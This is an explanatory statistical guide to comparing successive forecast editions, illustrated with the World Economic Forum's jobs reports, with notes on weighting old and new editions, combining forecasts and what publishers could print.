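1. Write down the target date, population and definition for both editions. If the target dates differ, the change in the headline is not a revision. Check the length of the period too. The World Economic Forum's *User Guide* to the 2023 jobs report calls churn a five-year figure, but the period runs from 2023 to 2027, which is five years only if both of those years count in full.
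2. Find the gross flows behind any net figure. If the publisher gives only the net, treat its sign with suspicion.
3. Divide the flows by the population to get rates. Work from the unrounded numbers where possible.
4. Look for a bridge. If there isn't one, look for people who answered both times, or for a rerun of the old method on new data. Any of these is better than an outsider's arithmetic.
5. Split the change between population and rates in both orders. If the two orders disagree about whether a cause raised or lowered the headline, the split can't settle it.
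6. Ask whether the sign survives other reasonable methods. Sometimes the size is uncertain but the sign isn't, as in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, where the low and high estimates are both speed-ups.
7. Only then combine the editions, or decide to use the newest alone.

Some series need only part of this procedure. The IMF forecast the same country's growth for the same year each time, so a reader can go straight from the first step to the sixth.

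### The jobs reports of January 2025 and December 2026

The Forum's forecast rose from a net gain of 78 million jobs in January 2025 to 89 million in December 2026, which looks like a small improvement.

The two editions cover 2025 to 2030 and 2027 to 2032, so they share only three years. If employers had the same expectations for those three years in both editions, but expected employment to grow by 0.7 percentage points more in 2025–2027 than in 2030–2032, that difference alone would explain the fall in the net rate from 6.6 to 5.9 per cent.

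Even the length of the first period is a little unclear. According to the World Economic Forum, employers answered between May and September 2024, and the part of the survey about occupations covered "2024-2030", so an employer who counted from the survey date was describing almost six years. A rise of 6.6 per cent is about 1.3 per cent a year over five years but 1.1 per cent over six. The later edition's rate, 1.2 per cent a year over five years, falls between the two.

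Rounding can also obscure whether a forecast has changed. For the January 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum printed gains of 14 per cent, losses of 8 per cent and a net gain of 7 per cent. Subtracting 8 from 14 gives 6, which is also the net figure it published in December 2026. A reader could find a fall of one point or no fall, depending on whether they started from the printed 7 or the subtracted 6.

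The job counts are a better guide. The 2025 base was 1.18 billion workers, and the later base works out to between 1.47 and 1.53 billion, allowing for rounding in the published churn rate.

| Share of workers covered | January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs gained | 14.4% | 14.2% to 14.8% |
| Jobs lost | 7.8% | 8.3% to 8.7% |
| Net | 6.6% | 5.8% to 6.1% |

So the net rate did fall because employers expected to lose more jobs. The rate of gains may have risen or fallen slightly.

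The Forum has published no bridge between these two editions and no separate results for companies that answered both times. That leaves splitting the change of 11 million jobs both ways, with 1.5 billion as the later base:

| Order of changes | Due to new rates | Due to larger population | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, then rates | −10m | +21m | +11m |
| Rates, then population | −8m | +19m | +11m |
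| Average of both orders | −9m | +20m | +11m |

Here the two orders agree. The headline rose only because the Forum applied the rates to more workers. Employers' answers alone would have lowered it by 7 to 11 million jobs, a range that allows for the uncertain base.

The smaller forecast for farm work accounts for the whole fall, so the fall doesn't show that employers became gloomier in general. If farm roles still employ a little over 200 million people, the net rate for all other work rose from about 4.4 to 5.9 per cent. That employment figure is a guess, but the rate for other work rises for any plausible number of farm workers. The overall decline therefore fails the sixth step.

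The same conversion makes the growth in AI's expected effects look smaller. The number of jobs that employers expected AI to create or displace nearly doubled, but as a share of workers covered it rose by a little under half, from 1.7 to 2.5 per cent.

The net gain is less sensitive to errors than the change between editions. In December 2026 employers expected to add 170 jobs for every 100 lost, so only a large error in the rates would turn the gain into a loss. But this applies only to the roles the survey covers. In 2025 a 5 per cent decline among the 1.58 billion workers in other roles would have cancelled the expected gain.

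### The case for using only the newest edition

Many readers ignore the older editions, and often they are right to. How much an old edition should still count is a case of what statisticians call signal extraction, which means estimating one quantity from several imperfect readings of it. For two forecasts of the same target, a simple version is

best estimate = new + k × (new − old)

where k depends on how the forecaster works:

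| How the forecaster works | k | Weight on old | Weight on new |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new edition uses everything the old one did | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each edition has a separate error of the same size | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each edition closes half the remaining gap | +1 | −1 | 2 |

The first row corresponds to what Mankiw and Shapiro called news, which they found in revisions to American output. When revisions are news, the earlier edition adds no information to the later one.

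In the second row the errors are noise, and an average of the two editions has a smaller error than either. If the editions differ in accuracy, the best weights are inversely proportional to their squared errors.

For the cautious forecaster in the third row, the old edition is useful only because it shows which way the forecast is moving. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's estimate for the average forecast of US inflation corresponds to a k of about 1.2.

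The case for using the newest edition is very strong for budgets, because averaging CBO's 2001 surplus projection with its current projection would include tax rates and spending plans that Congress abandoned long ago. The case is nearly as strong for Antarctica, where the earlier models lacked a process that scientists now know to be important. For jobs, the newest report has the largest sample.

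The argument is weaker for the jobs reports because the Forum calculates each edition's rates only from that year's answers. A quirk in who answered in 2026 therefore affects the newest edition as much as a quirk in 2023 affected the 2023 edition. If employers' real expectations change slowly, the older surveys still provide some information about them.

### Combining three jobs forecasts

The last three editions give net rates of −2.1, +6.6 and about +6 per cent, which average +3.5 per cent. Judging how reliable that average is requires an estimate of how far each rate might be off because of the sample, the question and the mix of roles.

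Suppose that error is 5 percentage points for each edition. This is an assumption, not a measurement. For n editions with error σ, where the errors have correlation ρ, the standard error of the average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the standard error is 5 / √3, or 2.9 points. But the editions probably share some errors, because the Forum always surveys large companies and leaves out small ones. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error is 4.1 points. The table also shows two other ways of combining the editions. Its last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

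| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Chance that the true figure is a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, independent errors | +3.5% | 2.9 | 89% |
| Average, correlation of 0.5 | +3.5% | 4.1 | 80% |
| Newest edition only | +6% | 5.0 | 88% |
| Average, with twice the error for 2023, independent | +5.4% | 3.3 | 95% |

The last row adjusts for the different question asked in 2023. All four methods estimate a gain, but none of the estimates is at least two standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

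That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed error of 5 points. With independent errors of 3 points, the plain average would be two standard errors above zero. The three rates have a standard deviation of 4.9, about what errors of 5 points would produce. But some of that spread may be real change in employers' plans, which would make 5 too high. The assumed error could also be too low, because an error shared by all three editions wouldn't show up in the spread.

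The average also mixes forecasts for 2023 to 2027, 2025 to 2030 and 2027 to 2032, so it isn't a forecast for any particular date. At best, it describes what large employers since 2023 have typically expected over a five-year period.

Errors that editions share make their average less reliable, but they cancel when one edition is subtracted from another. If each edition has a standard error of 5 points, the difference between two editions has a standard error of 7.1 points when their errors are independent and 5 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The 8.7-point swing from −2.1 to +6.6 per cent is therefore 1.2 standard errors in the first case and 1.7 in the second. The 0.7-point fall between the two latest editions is tiny in both cases.

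### What publishers could print

Most of this work would be unnecessary if publishers printed a few more lines, and several already do. CBO's January 2002 outlook has a summary table of changes since the previous January and an appendix of changes since August, so readers could compare the new outlook with either edition. Another appendix covers how changes in assumptions affect the projections.

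It also helps to know what stayed the same. The Congressional Budget Office's *Updated Budget Projections* for 2012 to 2022 used the same economic forecast as in January, but incorporated recent laws and updated technical assumptions. The projected deficit for 2012 rose by $93 billion, while the projected total for the following decade fell by $186 billion. A headline could have reported either change, but neither resulted from a change in the economic forecast.

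The World Economic Forum already compares editions where the data allow it. In December 2026 it reported that employers expected 40 per cent of workers' core skills to change within five years, "broadly stable" compared with 39 per cent in 2025, and that 64 workers in 100 would need training, up from 59. These are shares, so the number of workers covered doesn't distort them as it does the job totals. The Forum could also print the net growth rate for both editions, next to the exact number of workers behind each, and apply the new rates to the old worker counts, which needs no new data.

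Two further practices would help when the respondents or the questions change between editions. Any survey with returning respondents could report their results separately, as METR did for developers who had taken part before, or compare the same people's answers to the same question, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its panellists. Surveys could also ask the same people about several dates in identical wording, as METR did with technical workers. The median respondent put the gain in the value of their work from AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Because the same group answered all three questions, changes in the sample or wording can't explain the rise. However, the March 2025 figure relies on memory, which METR's earlier trial gave good reason to distrust.

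When a publisher has to change a question, it can ask a random half of respondents the old version for one edition. AI Impacts already divides its respondents this way to compare wordings. If the Forum had done this in 2025, it could have measured how much of the 92-million-job swing came from asking for growth rates instead of workforce shares.
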